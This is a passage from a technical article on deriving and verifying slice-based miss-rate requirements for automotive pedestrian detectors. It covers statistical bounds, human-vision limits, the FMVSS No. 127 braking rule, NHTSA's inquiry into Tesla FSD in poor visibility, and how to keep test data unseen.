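Any of these assumptions could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the car meets such a pedestrian only once in 100 hours, it can miss one in 100,000.

Tests on slices cannot verify rates this small. By the rule of three, verifying a limit of one in 10 million takes about 30 million encounters without a failure. Even if the manufacturer gives unlit roads a third of the whole allowance, which raises the limit there to about 7 in 10 million, verifying it still takes about 4.5 million failure-free encounters on those roads. The more generous assumption about conflicts reduces the original 30 million to 300,000, but a test fleet is unlikely to record that many encounters in thick fog.

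A 1% limit on the detector's misses therefore makes sense only if something else prevents nearly all the collisions those misses would cause. In a car with emergency braking, the driver does this. If an attentive driver overlooks one conflict in 100,000 and the system misses 1% of those, both fail in one conflict out of 10 million. This calculation assumes that the driver and the system fail independently, which is probably untrue because darkness hides a pedestrian from both.

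A driverless car could use two perception systems, such as a camera and a radar, and brake if either detects the pedestrian. If the systems failed independently, each could miss about 0.03% of encounters and the pair would still meet the target. Testers can support that miss rate with roughly 9,500 failure-free encounters for each system. But a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both. If the radar fails on just 1% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the two fail together in about 3 encounters per million, more than 30 times the target.

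Checking for such shared failures is difficult because the camera misses so few people. A million encounters would produce only about 300 camera misses for testing the radar. Even if the radar found all 300 pedestrians, engineers could claim only that it misses fewer than 1% of the people the camera misses. They therefore need slices here to look for conditions in which both systems get worse at once, such as occlusion or heavy snow, rather than to prove the overall rate. They can then collect more data in those conditions.

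### What people can see

Another approach bases the required performance on human performance instead of an accident calculation. Hu and colleagues measured how much visual change people can tolerate in pictures of cars and turned the results into requirements. Their principle is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's either.

They calculate visual change from visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original image's information a viewer can still extract from the altered one:

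visual change = 1 − VIF, or 0 if the alteration does no visible harm

To find the limits, the researchers showed people an image for 200 milliseconds, then a pattern of noise, and asked whether the image contained a car. For each of the eight alterations, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image, giving 80,000 answers in total. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture, so no one could identify a car in a frosted image by remembering the clear one. The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the level at which people began to do significantly worse.

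They derived two kinds of requirement. "Correctness preservation" compares the model's answers with the correct ones. The model must be at least as accurate on altered images, up to the human limit, as on the originals. "Prediction preservation" compares the model's answers on the original and altered versions of each image. The model must keep its answer as often across the whole range of changes as it does for the slightest ones. Testers can check this without labels, so it suits large collections of unlabelled recordings. However, the check cannot replace a measured miss rate, because a model that misses a car in both versions has still preserved its prediction.

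The table gives the limits for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

| Alteration | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
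| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

A single severity limit for all alterations would therefore be wrong. By this measure, people tolerate almost complete loss of focus but only about half as much colour jitter. The limits also depend on the images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, the limit for correct answers falls from 0.84 to 0.61 for frost and from 0.94 to 0.60 for JPEG compression.

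Hu and colleagues found that random subsets of the ImageNet images gave similar results, so their limits should hold for new images from the same source. A car manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own camera. Hu and colleagues estimate that each alteration requires 1,000 seconds of human effort. This is too low because it counts only the 0.2 seconds each altered image is visible, not the time people need to answer.

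The limits also depend on the size of the experiment, because a small fall in human accuracy is statistically significant only with enough answers. With fewer participants, the researchers would have detected the fall only at a greater level of visual change, set a higher limit and so demanded more from the model. It would be better to decide in advance how large a fall matters, for example two percentage points, and find the level of visual change at which it occurs.

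### A requirement that an equally good model fails

The same problem affects the test of the model. Hu and colleagues checked ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on pictures with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 0.45 percentage points lower on the noisy pictures than on the originals, with a standard error of 0.61 points. To pass, a model has to show with 95% confidence that its accuracy has not fallen at all. The upper limit on the fall was

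0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45 percentage points

so ResNet50 failed. It also failed the check on unchanged predictions, where the measured fall was only 0.11 points.

Neither result is good evidence that noise harms the classifier, since both drops in accuracy are smaller than their standard errors. The rule allows no loss of accuracy, so a model that was equally accurate on noisy and clean images would pass only 5% of the time, however many images it was tested on. With the standard error in this example, a model would need to be about 2 percentage points more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones to pass 95% of the time.

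The remedy is to allow a stated margin. With a margin of two percentage points, ResNet50 would pass the accuracy check, because its upper limit, 1.45, is below two. But human vision gives no basis for choosing that margin, so the engineer has to work out from the hazard how much extra risk two points would cause.

A margin also makes it more important to divide the range of severity, because the rule compares average accuracy over all altered images within the human limit. Suppose a model is right on 90% of clean images and 90% of altered ones, except for the most altered tenth, where it is right on only 60%. Its average on altered images is then 87%. With enough test data, a margin of three points would accept this model, although it fails badly at a level of noise that people can cope with. Separate limits for mild, moderate and severe noise would prevent this.

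The rule also compares the model's performance on altered images only with its own performance on the originals. In a small example by Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 recognises one in three original pictures and one in three brightened ones, and still satisfies the requirement. An engineer should therefore also set a minimum accuracy. Otherwise, a developer could meet the requirement by making the model worse on clean images.

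Hu and colleagues applied their requirements to 13 pre-trained classifiers and report finding weaknesses that existing methods could not detect. This is plausible because many earlier checks cover only changes too small for people to notice. The wider range of severity is the most useful part of their method, and testers can adopt it without the zero margin.

### From a glimpse of a car to a pedestrian at night

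The 200-millisecond viewing time was meant to make the comparison between people and machines fair, but drivers usually have longer. A car at 50 km/h travels only 2.8 metres in 200 milliseconds, and a driver may watch a pedestrian for several seconds and notice how they move. People would probably tolerate more frost or noise if they looked for longer, so these limits may be too lenient for a model that receives many frames.

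The task was easier than driving in other ways. Participants knew what to look for and had only two possible answers, so guesses would be right about half the time. A driver has to notice a pedestrian without being told there might be one, and judge where that person is. Hu and colleagues also define their requirements for detection, using average precision instead of accuracy, but demonstrate them only on classification. To set limits for the crossing detector, researchers would have to ask people to find and mark pedestrians in street scenes, and include scenes with no pedestrians to count false alarms.

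Even a perfect experiment of this kind would give a poor target for detection in the dark. Drivers often fail to see pedestrians at night, so a detector that only matched them would leave much of the danger that emergency braking is supposed to reduce. Radar and infrared cameras can also detect people whom no driver could see. Human performance is most useful as a minimum where people see well. If most people can easily spot a pedestrian in light drizzle, a detector that misses one in ten is hard to justify. Where people see badly, the required performance should be based on the risk.

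### The American rule for emergency braking

Regulators have already set the required result for some slices. In 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). The system must respond to both vehicles and pedestrians, and NHTSA tests it in daylight and darkness. The agency expects the rule to save at least 362 lives a year.

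According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle and 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. However, it must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead only at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). In the pedestrian tests, it must avoid hitting a dummy across a range of scenarios and speeds.

FMVSS No. 127 in effect sets separate limits for two slices. Separate limits are right because the insurance study found a clear overall benefit from emergency braking but none in unlit darkness.

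The limits apply to the whole car, so engineers still have to work out what the detector must do. Stopping from 72 km/h on a dry road takes about 35 metres under the assumptions used earlier. A detector that first finds pedestrians at 30 metres in the dark could not prevent a collision at that speed, even if it misses none at shorter range. The manufacturer could improve the detector, shorten the delay or fit better headlights.

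Passing a track test is also weak evidence about a miss rate. Suppose testers run a scenario five times and the car never touches the dummy. The exact bound then supports only the claim that the car would hit the dummy in fewer than 45% of such runs. A car that hits the dummy in 10% of runs would still pass all five 59% of the time. The rule therefore sets a minimum for emergency braking, and a manufacturer of driverless cars would need much stricter limits and far more data. If its cars also drive in heavy rain or snow, the manufacturer has to derive limits for those conditions itself.

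### A deadline in doubt

Manufacturers originally had until September 2029 to comply, and small manufacturers until September 2030. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed to delay both dates by two years. The change is not final, and the public has 60 days to comment, despite the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), published a week later, still gives 2029 as the current deadline. The car industry has also challenged the rule in court, and National Law Review describes the case as on hold.

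NHTSA's technical reason for the delay is that model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade news report, quotes the proposal's concern about "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply".

This view is less optimistic than the one NHTSA took in 2024, when it argued that higher performance was already practicable because many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the dummy in its tests. Both findings can be true, since many cars can pass many tests while the fleet as a whole still fails in the hardest conditions. A forecast based only on the dark, high-speed tests might have been more cautious.

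Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points out that about 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. That figure is weak evidence that manufacturers could comply with the rule. According to IIHS, the industry's voluntary commitment, under which most cars got these systems, requires only that a car slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could meet that standard without detecting pedestrians. The statement is more convincing when it argues that, during the delay, people will continue to die in crashes that better systems would prevent.

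NHTSA is also asking for evidence about false braking. A limit on misses needs a limit on false detections alongside it, because developers can reduce misses by lowering the detector's confidence cut-off until the car brakes for shadows. Land Line reports that truck drivers complained of systems that reacted to the shadow of an overpass. An investigation into certain Freightliner trucks began with 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present, and some of those trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

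Limits on ghost detections have to reflect how many images a car processes. At 30 images a second, SMIRK's limit of 0.1% per image permits 108 ghost detections an hour. Most would last only one frame, so they would cause no braking if the car waits for confirmation. For the safety requirement, engineers should therefore count false braking events per hour, separately for conditions such as low sun and wet roads, where shadows and reflections are common.

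### Limits copied from the model's results

When a detector cannot meet a limit, the easiest response is to loosen the limit. Suppose it misses 4% of pedestrians on dry days, 9% in rain and 18% on unlit roads. If an engineer sets the limits at 5%, 10% and 20%, the detector passes in every slice, but only because the limits are its test results rounded up. They aren't based on stopping distances, deaths or acceptable risk.

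Such a requirement is still useful, but only for catching regressions. If a later version of the detector misses 14% in the rain, it will exceed the 10% limit, and engineers will know that it has become worse. They can keep limits of this kind, provided they label them as regression checks and do not cite them as evidence of safety.

Circular limits can be hard to recognise because someone can usually justify them afterwards. One warning sign is that every limit lies just above the measured result. Another is that the limits are loosest where a miss does the most harm. The surest check is to ask for the calculation behind each limit, including its assumptions about speed, braking and exposure, and see whether it gives the same limit without the test results.

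Requirements should take feasibility into account. Under American law, a vehicle safety standard must be practicable as well as meet the need for safety, and a limit that no car can meet would take every car off the market. NHTSA's proposal mainly delays the deadline, so cars would still have to avoid pedestrians in the dark, but later. Lowering the required performance to what cars from 2025 achieve would instead redefine the danger as acceptable. NHTSA could still do that, since it has also invited comments on whether core parts of the rule are practicable.

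A manufacturer has more freedom than a regulator because it can choose where and how fast its car drives, and slice results help it choose. It first sets the required miss rate based on the hazard, then measures performance against distance, light or rainfall to find where the detector meets that rate. In an invented example, the maximum miss rate on unlit, dry roads is 5%, and testers record 400 independent encounters at each distance.

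| Distance to pedestrian | Misses | Measured miss rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 30 m | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| 40 m | 20 | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| 50 m | 60 | 15.0% | 18.3% |

The measured rate at 40 metres is exactly 5%, but the upper bound shows that the true rate could easily be higher. The detector therefore meets the limit only up to 30 metres. If the testers decide in advance to start at the shortest distance and stop at the first failure, they don't need to correct for testing several distances.

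The stopping formula, solved for speed, then gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within a distance d:

v = a · (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With a range of 30 metres and the same half-second delay, the car may drive at up to 66 km/h on a dry road. If the detector had the same range in other conditions, the limit would be 54 km/h on wet roads and 36 km/h on snow. Its range is probably shorter in those conditions, so the testers have to measure it in each one before they can set the speed limit.

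The required miss rate stays at 5%, and the results determine only how the car may be used. If the resulting speed is too low to be practical, or would create a danger from faster traffic behind, the manufacturer can add a sensor, improve the detector or exclude unlit roads from the ODD.

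## Writing the requirement and judging whether it is met

Once a slice has a limit, testers can compare the detector's results with it and decide whether the detector passes, fails, or has too little evidence to judge. An invented example shows all three outcomes.

In the example, the driver of the crossing car remains responsible for braking. The detector may miss at most 2% of pedestrians in daytime fog, a limit derived from an analysis of stopping distances and risk. Testers collect 600 independent encounters in each of three fog bands and calculate the exact upper bound on the miss rate at 95% confidence.

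| Fog band | Visibility | Misses in 600 | Measured miss rate | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 200 to 500 m | 4 | 0.7% | 1.5% | pass |
| Moderate | 100 to 200 m | 9 | 1.5% | 2.6% | not enough evidence |
| Thick | 50 to 100 m | 31 | 5.2% | 6.9% | fail |

The detector passes in light fog because even the upper bound is below 2%. In moderate fog, the measured rate is also below 2%, but the upper bound is not. The lower bound, calculated the same way, is 0.8%, so the true rate could be on either side of the limit. In thick fog, the lower bound is 3.8%, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the 31 misses.

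Testers can calculate the number of misses for each verdict before they start. With 600 encounters and a 2% limit on the miss rate, 6 or fewer misses is a pass, 7 to 18 is inconclusive, and 19 or more is a failure.

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose a similar rule in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (2025). A model passes in a given condition if the probability that it reaches the target is at least 1 − α, where α is the accepted risk, such as 5%. Calculating this probability requires an assumption, made before the test, about how likely each miss rate is. If all miss rates are assumed equally likely, the probability that the true rate is at most 2% is about 99% in light fog, 76% in moderate fog and practically zero in thick fog. The verdicts are therefore the same as under the earlier rule. Moustafa and colleagues would call the result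 in moderate fog a "data gap" and the one in thick fog a "confirmed performance gap".

### A second test for moderate fog

If the detector's true miss rate in moderate fog is 1.5%, a new test needs about 4,400 encounters for an 80% chance of passing. It needs that many because 1.5% is close to the limit. A detector with a true rate of 1% would need only about 1,000, so it may be cheaper to improve the detector than to prove that the current one is good enough.

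Testers should not add a few encounters at a time and stop as soon as the upper bound falls below 2%, because a bad detector gets another chance to pass each time they check. Even two separate tests at 95% confidence raise the risk of wrongly passing it from 5% to almost 10%. If testers plan for a second test in advance, they can run each at 97.5%. Light fog still passes at that level, with an upper bound of 1.7%, but the second test for moderate fog needs more encounters, about 5,700.

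### The full text

The requirement combines a performance level with the conditions under which it must hold, as Shahbeigi and colleagues propose. For light fog, it could read:

> This requirement applies when the car approaches a pedestrian crossing in daylight at up to 60 km/h and a calibrated sensor on the car measures a visibility (meteorological optical range) of at least 200 metres and less than 500 metres. By the time the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall detect every pedestrian who is then on the crossing or within one metre of it, with an IoU of at least 0.5. From that point until the car stops or reaches the crossing, the detector shall miss each of these pedestrians in at most one of any five consecutive frames. Each approach to one pedestrian is one encounter, and an encounter is a miss if the detector breaks either detection condition. The true miss rate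 shall be at most 2%. The manufacturer shall demonstrate this with an exact binomial upper bound at 95% confidence from at least 600 encounters. Testers shall select the encounters at random from real road recordings in this fog band, each from a different drive. Developers shall not have used these recordings to train or adjust the detector. The manufacturer shall report results from artificial or simulated fog separately.

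The other two bands need the same text with different visibility figures. At 60 km/h, the car takes about 36 metres to stop on a wet road after a half-second delay, so a distance of 50 metres leaves a margin of 14 metres.

The requirement covers only pedestrians who are already at the crossing when the car is 50 metres away. Pedestrians who step out later need a separate requirement with a shorter distance. The manufacturer also needs a limit on false braking in the same fog.

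Recording 600 separate foggy drives for each band would be expensive. A manufacturer could instead take several encounters from each drive, provided it adjusts the bound to account for the similarity between encounters from the same drive.

The requirement includes the upper bound, so a lack of evidence counts against the manufacturer. The car may not use the system in moderate fog until a second test succeeds. This restriction is the same for the driver as the one in thick fog, although it leaves the engineers with different work.

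### Why the detector fails in thick fog

The right response to the 31 misses depends on their cause. Abrecht and colleagues point out that very different conditions can lead to the same wrong output and may need different remedies. Developers can start by showing the 31 recordings to people. If they easily find 25 of the pedestrians, those images contain enough information, and a better-trained detector could probably use it. If they find only five, more training is unlikely to help much.

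When training is the problem, developers still have to find out what data are missing. Moustafa and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap. The training set might contain hardly any thick fog, plenty of fog but few pedestrians in it, or many pedestrians in fog who all look alike, perhaps because one car recorded them on the same road. Another 10,000 frames from that road would do little to close the third gap.

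Moustafa and colleagues propose using synthetic images to find and close these gaps in two stages. In the first, engineers generate test images for combinations of conditions from the ODD and compare the model's results with the requirements. To keep the number of images manageable, they combine many conditions only where a failure would be dangerous. In the second stage, they generate training images for the conditions in which the model did badly, mix these with real images, retrain the model and test it again. Each round can also lead them to revise the requirements.

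The two stages make sense, but the paper is a proposal and includes no experiment. Moustafa and colleagues claim that their approach "effectively mitigates model limitations", but without results it is unknown which gaps the method would find in practice or how much the extra images would improve performance.

In the fog experiments by Mohamed and Huang, described earlier, training on artificial fog alone did not improve detection in real fog, but using it before training on real fog seemed to help slightly. If the same generator supplies both the training and the test images, the model could learn the generator's quirks and only appear to improve, so testers need images of real thick fog for the final judgement.

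### Other ways to deal with the failure

If the pedestrians are invisible in the image, the car needs a sensor that works better in fog, such as radar. Abrecht and colleagues limit their analysis to systems whose sensors stay the same, because a new type of sensor would change the task or the relevance of the other components. After adding radar, engineers would have to derive new limits for the camera and radar together, then look for pedestrians that both miss.

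A lower speed is the right response if the detector does find the pedestrians, but too late for the car to stop. Suppose further tests show that the detector meets the 2% limit in thick fog at 30 metres. The same 14-metre margin leaves the car 16 metres to stop, which allows about 37 km/h on a wet road. That speed might be acceptable in a town but not on a fast road.

If none of these measures is practical, the manufacturer can exclude thick fog from the ODD. This is reasonable where thick fog is rare and drivers can manage without the system, though customers on a foggy coast would lose it for much of the winter. A car can enter a bank of fog halfway through a journey, so it needs a monitor that recognises the fog and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or handing control to the driver. Stating the exclusion in the owner's manual is not enough. The lower speed limit needs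 the same monitor, because the car must detect thick fog before it can slow down for it.

### A requirement for the monitor

The monitor can fail too, so it needs its own requirement. Suppose the car encounters 1,000 pedestrians in thick fog. The detector misses 52 of them, and the monitor recognises the fog in 900 of the encounters. If the two fail independently, about five pedestrians are missed without a fallback. But if the monitor fails in the same encounters as the detector, which is a real possibility when both depend on the same camera, all 52 could be missed without a fallback. Testers should therefore count the encounters in which both fail.

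The warning also has to come early enough for the driver to stop. At 60 km/h, a driver who takes three seconds to look up and start braking travels 50 metres in that time, then needs another 28 metres to stop on a wet road. In thick fog, a pedestrian 78 metres away may still be invisible to both the driver and the camera. The monitor therefore has to respond to the fog itself, without waiting for the camera to detect a pedestrian.

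The monitor's trigger also needs a margin for measurement error. The detector has passed only where visibility is at least 200 metres. If the car's visibility sensor can read up to 25% too high, the monitor should trigger at a reading of 250 metres, because true visibility may then be only 200. A wider margin makes the car safer but causes more unnecessary handovers, and drivers who get too many may ignore the warnings. The requirement should limit both missed fog and false alarms.

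### The American inquiry into Tesla

An American inquiry provides evidence of how such a monitor performs on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies only on cameras. Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021 and developed a "degradation detection system" to recognise when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

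NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opens the current stage of the investigation, an engineering analysis that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, dust and other airborne obscurants, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor is useless if its warning fails at the same time as the detector.

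Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This is weak reassurance, since a warning that affects a crash may not prevent it, and the analysis implies that the other six would have happened anyway. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

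The crashes are not enough to estimate how often the monitor fails, because NHTSA selected cases that ended in a crash, and a timely warning would usually leave no report. An estimate would require a count of all the times FSD drove into glare or dust, including the uneventful ones.

In a letter sent on 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for some of the information that a slice-based requirement contains. It asks for the maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the severity of each in measurable terms such as visibility. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, how long the system takes to recognise the others, and how soon it then warns the driver.

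A maximum detection distance needs an accompanying miss rate. A detector that finds one vehicle in ten at 150 metres could have a maximum of 150 metres, although relying on it at that range would be unsafe. A more useful figure would be the distance at which the system still finds, say, 98% of vehicles.

The letter also defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear. General rain and darkness may fall outside this definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The inquiry therefore covers only some of the conditions that impair a camera's view, and its outcome will be of little use in judging FSD on an unlit road.

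Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extends the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about individual crashes and Tesla's own tests. The answers about detection distances and unrecognised conditions were still due on 12 August.

The inquiry has not established a defect. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a Tesla struck a parked patrol car in California on 13 October, describes the inquiry as still under way. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on during that crash or that poor visibility contributed to it.

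### The fog results in a safety case

In a safety case, each slice result supports one narrow claim, and the whole argument needs several others. If the manufacturer restricts the system to light fog for now, the relevant part could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| In light fog by day, the detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians | 600 road encounters with 4 misses | few encounters near the edge of the band |
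| In thicker fog, the car hands control to the driver in time | tests of the monitor on the road | late warnings or wrong visibility readings |
| The tested conditions match the fog in which customers drive | weather records and fleet data | untested combinations, such as fog with a dirty lens |
| A missed pedestrian seldom leads to a collision | tests of the whole car with ordinary drivers | drivers who see no better than the camera |

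Shahbeigi and colleagues expect requirements in this form to make a safety case more modular and easier to trace. This is true of the first claim in the case, because a new result for light fog replaces one piece of evidence without changing the others. The last claim is less modular, because the total risk depends on the results from every slice.

The three visibility bands have no gaps between them, but the test data may include few encounters from part of a band. Suppose only 40 of the 600 encounters in light fog were at visibilities of 200 to 250 metres, and three of the four misses were among them. The measured miss rate there is 7.5%, with an upper bound of 18%, but the band as a whole still passes because most of the encounters were in thinner fog. Testers can guard against this by publishing the number of encounters and misses for each 50 metres of visibility.

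Fog combined with another condition needs its own entry. The 600 encounters took place in daylight, so they support no claim about fog at night. Some may have involved a dirty lens or a partly hidden pedestrian, but probably too few to judge those conditions separately. Engineers have to test each combination that could be dangerous, exclude it, or explain why it is no worse than the conditions they tested.

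The step from detector errors to harm requires figures that no slice test can supply. Suppose the car comes upon a pedestrian in light fog whom it would hit if nobody braked, and this happens once in 10,000 hours. The detector misses at most 1.5% of these pedestrians, and the driver fails to brake for 1% of those it misses. The upper estimate is then

(1 / 10,000) × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 collisions in 100 million hours

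If the same fog hides the pedestrian from the driver, the driver might fail in 20% of these cases instead of 1%. The number of collisions would then be 20 times as high, although the detector's result is the same. The manufacturer therefore needs to test both drivers and cameras in fog.

A detection also doesn't guarantee that the car stops. The planning software might predict that the pedestrian will wait, or the road might be more slippery than the engineers assumed. Tests of the whole car can reveal such problems, which can occur even if the detector's score is perfect.

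### If every slice passes

Someone could object that a detector can pass in every slice and the car can still be unsafe. The objection is correct, and the numbers can be large. Suppose the slices cover 97% of all encounters, and the detector misses exactly 2% in each. If it misses half the pedestrians in the remaining 3%, the total miss rate is

0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 50% = 3.4%

Almost half of all the misses would then come from conditions that nobody listed.

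Slice results are still useful because a single clear failure shows that a requirement is not met. The failure in thick fog would count against the car even if the detector passed in a hundred other conditions. A pass shows only that the detector met the requirement in the conditions tested, and the safety case has to include that limit.

Testers can also draw a random sample of encounters from ordinary driving and set aside those that belong to no slice. They can then measure what share of encounters the slices leave out and how often the detector fails in them. If 300 of 10,000 sampled encounters belong to no slice, a miss rate of 50% among those 300 would be obvious. A much rarer hazard might not appear in the sample at all, so the manufacturer also has to watch for unlisted conditions after the car goes on sale.

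### Retesting each version

Suppose developers retrain the detector with more images of thick fog and run the old and new versions on the same encounters, with a 2% limit in every slice:

| Slice, 600 encounters each | Misses, old version | Misses, new version | Verdict on new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3 | 11 | not enough evidence |
| Light fog | 4 | 5 | pass |
| Moderate fog | 9 | 6 | pass |
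| Thick fog | 31 | 14 | not enough evidence |

The retraining helped in thick fog but seems to have made the detector worse on clear days, which are far more common. If the developers had rerun only the fog slices, they would have counted the new version as a success.

Running both versions on the same encounters makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that on clear days the new version misses nine pedestrians the old one found, and finds one the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split this bad or worse for the new one would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The developers have good reason to investigate, even though 11 misses in 600 would not prove that the new version exceeds the limit.

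Which tests to repeat depends on what has changed. New planning software doesn't change the detector's slice results, but the manufacturer has to repeat the tests of the whole car. A new camera, windscreen or image-processing setting changes the detector's input, so the manufacturer has to retest the detector on every slice. The same applies after a change to the part of the network that processes all images.

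Tesla made a change of this last kind in November 2026. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the release notes for version 15 of FSD list an upgraded vision encoder, which turns images into features for the rest of the network. Tesla claims this improves the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25.

Even if the figure is right, it does not show that every condition improved. Suppose the old version needed 100 critical interventions over some distance, one of them in glare, and the new version needs four over the same distance, again with one in glare. The total has fallen by a factor of 25 without any improvement in glare.

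In its letter, NHTSA also asks how Tesla defines "regressions", which Tesla's internal documents often use as a measure of performance, and whether the definition has changed. If a manufacturer changes the definition between two versions, it cannot use the number of regressions to show that the second is better.

### Keeping the test data unseen

A test set becomes less reliable each time developers use its results to change the model. If they study the 31 pedestrians the detector missed in thick fog and add similar images to the training data, the detector may learn those particular scenes without getting much better in other fog. A good score on the same 600 encounters would then overstate how well it detects pedestrians in fog.

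The problem can arise even if no developer sees an image. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a detector, all with a true miss rate just above 2%. Each has about a 4% chance of passing a test of 600 encounters. If their results are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one passes. Versions of the same detector tend to miss the same people, so the real chance is lower, but the company would still be choosing a version that passed by luck.

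A common precaution is to keep two test sets. Developers can use the first as often as they like, while a separate team keeps the second and uses it only on versions the company intends to release. If the team reports only whether the detector passed on each slice, developers have less information they could use to fit the detector to the test. Once a developer has examined an encounter from the second set in detail, the team should move it to the first set and replace it.

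Replacing 600 encounters in thick fog for every release would be impractical, so the manufacturer has to choose where new data matter most. In the example, moderate fog is a good candidate because the new version passes there with six misses, the highest number allowed, on encounters the testers had already used once. With a fresh set, it might easily miss seven and fail.

### Revising the slices from field data

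ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in use. Abrecht and colleagues say this monitoring is meant to check the earlier risk estimates and identify new risks as the surroundings change. Sensors can also produce different data as they age, so a detector that passed with new cameras may need another test with cameras that have spent several years on the road.

Field data can show that a difficult condition is more common than the engineers assumed. The total number of misses may then be too high even if every slice meets its limit. Field data can also lead to new slices. For example, after several reports of late braking for people with umbrellas, engineers could define a slice for such people and test the model on new encounters with them.

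The main difficulty is that a car has no direct record of the pedestrians its detector misses. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian who then steps back, the log may show no sign of the failure. Engineers have to look for indirect signs, such as a driver braking suddenly or a radar reading with no matching camera detection. These signs reveal some failures, but counting them does not give the miss rate.

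Even crashes can be missing from the data. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter about Tesla's crash data that a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that transmits the report.

Such losses can distort the priorities as well as the total. Suppose a fleet has 100 minor collisions in clear weather and 20 severe ones in fog. If the manufacturer receives data on 95% of the minor collisions but only half of the severe ones, it will count 95 and 10, and fog will seem to account for fewer than one collision in ten instead of one in six. Police reports and insurance claims do not depend on the car's transmitter, so the manufacturer should check its own records against them before it lowers the priority of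 a slice.
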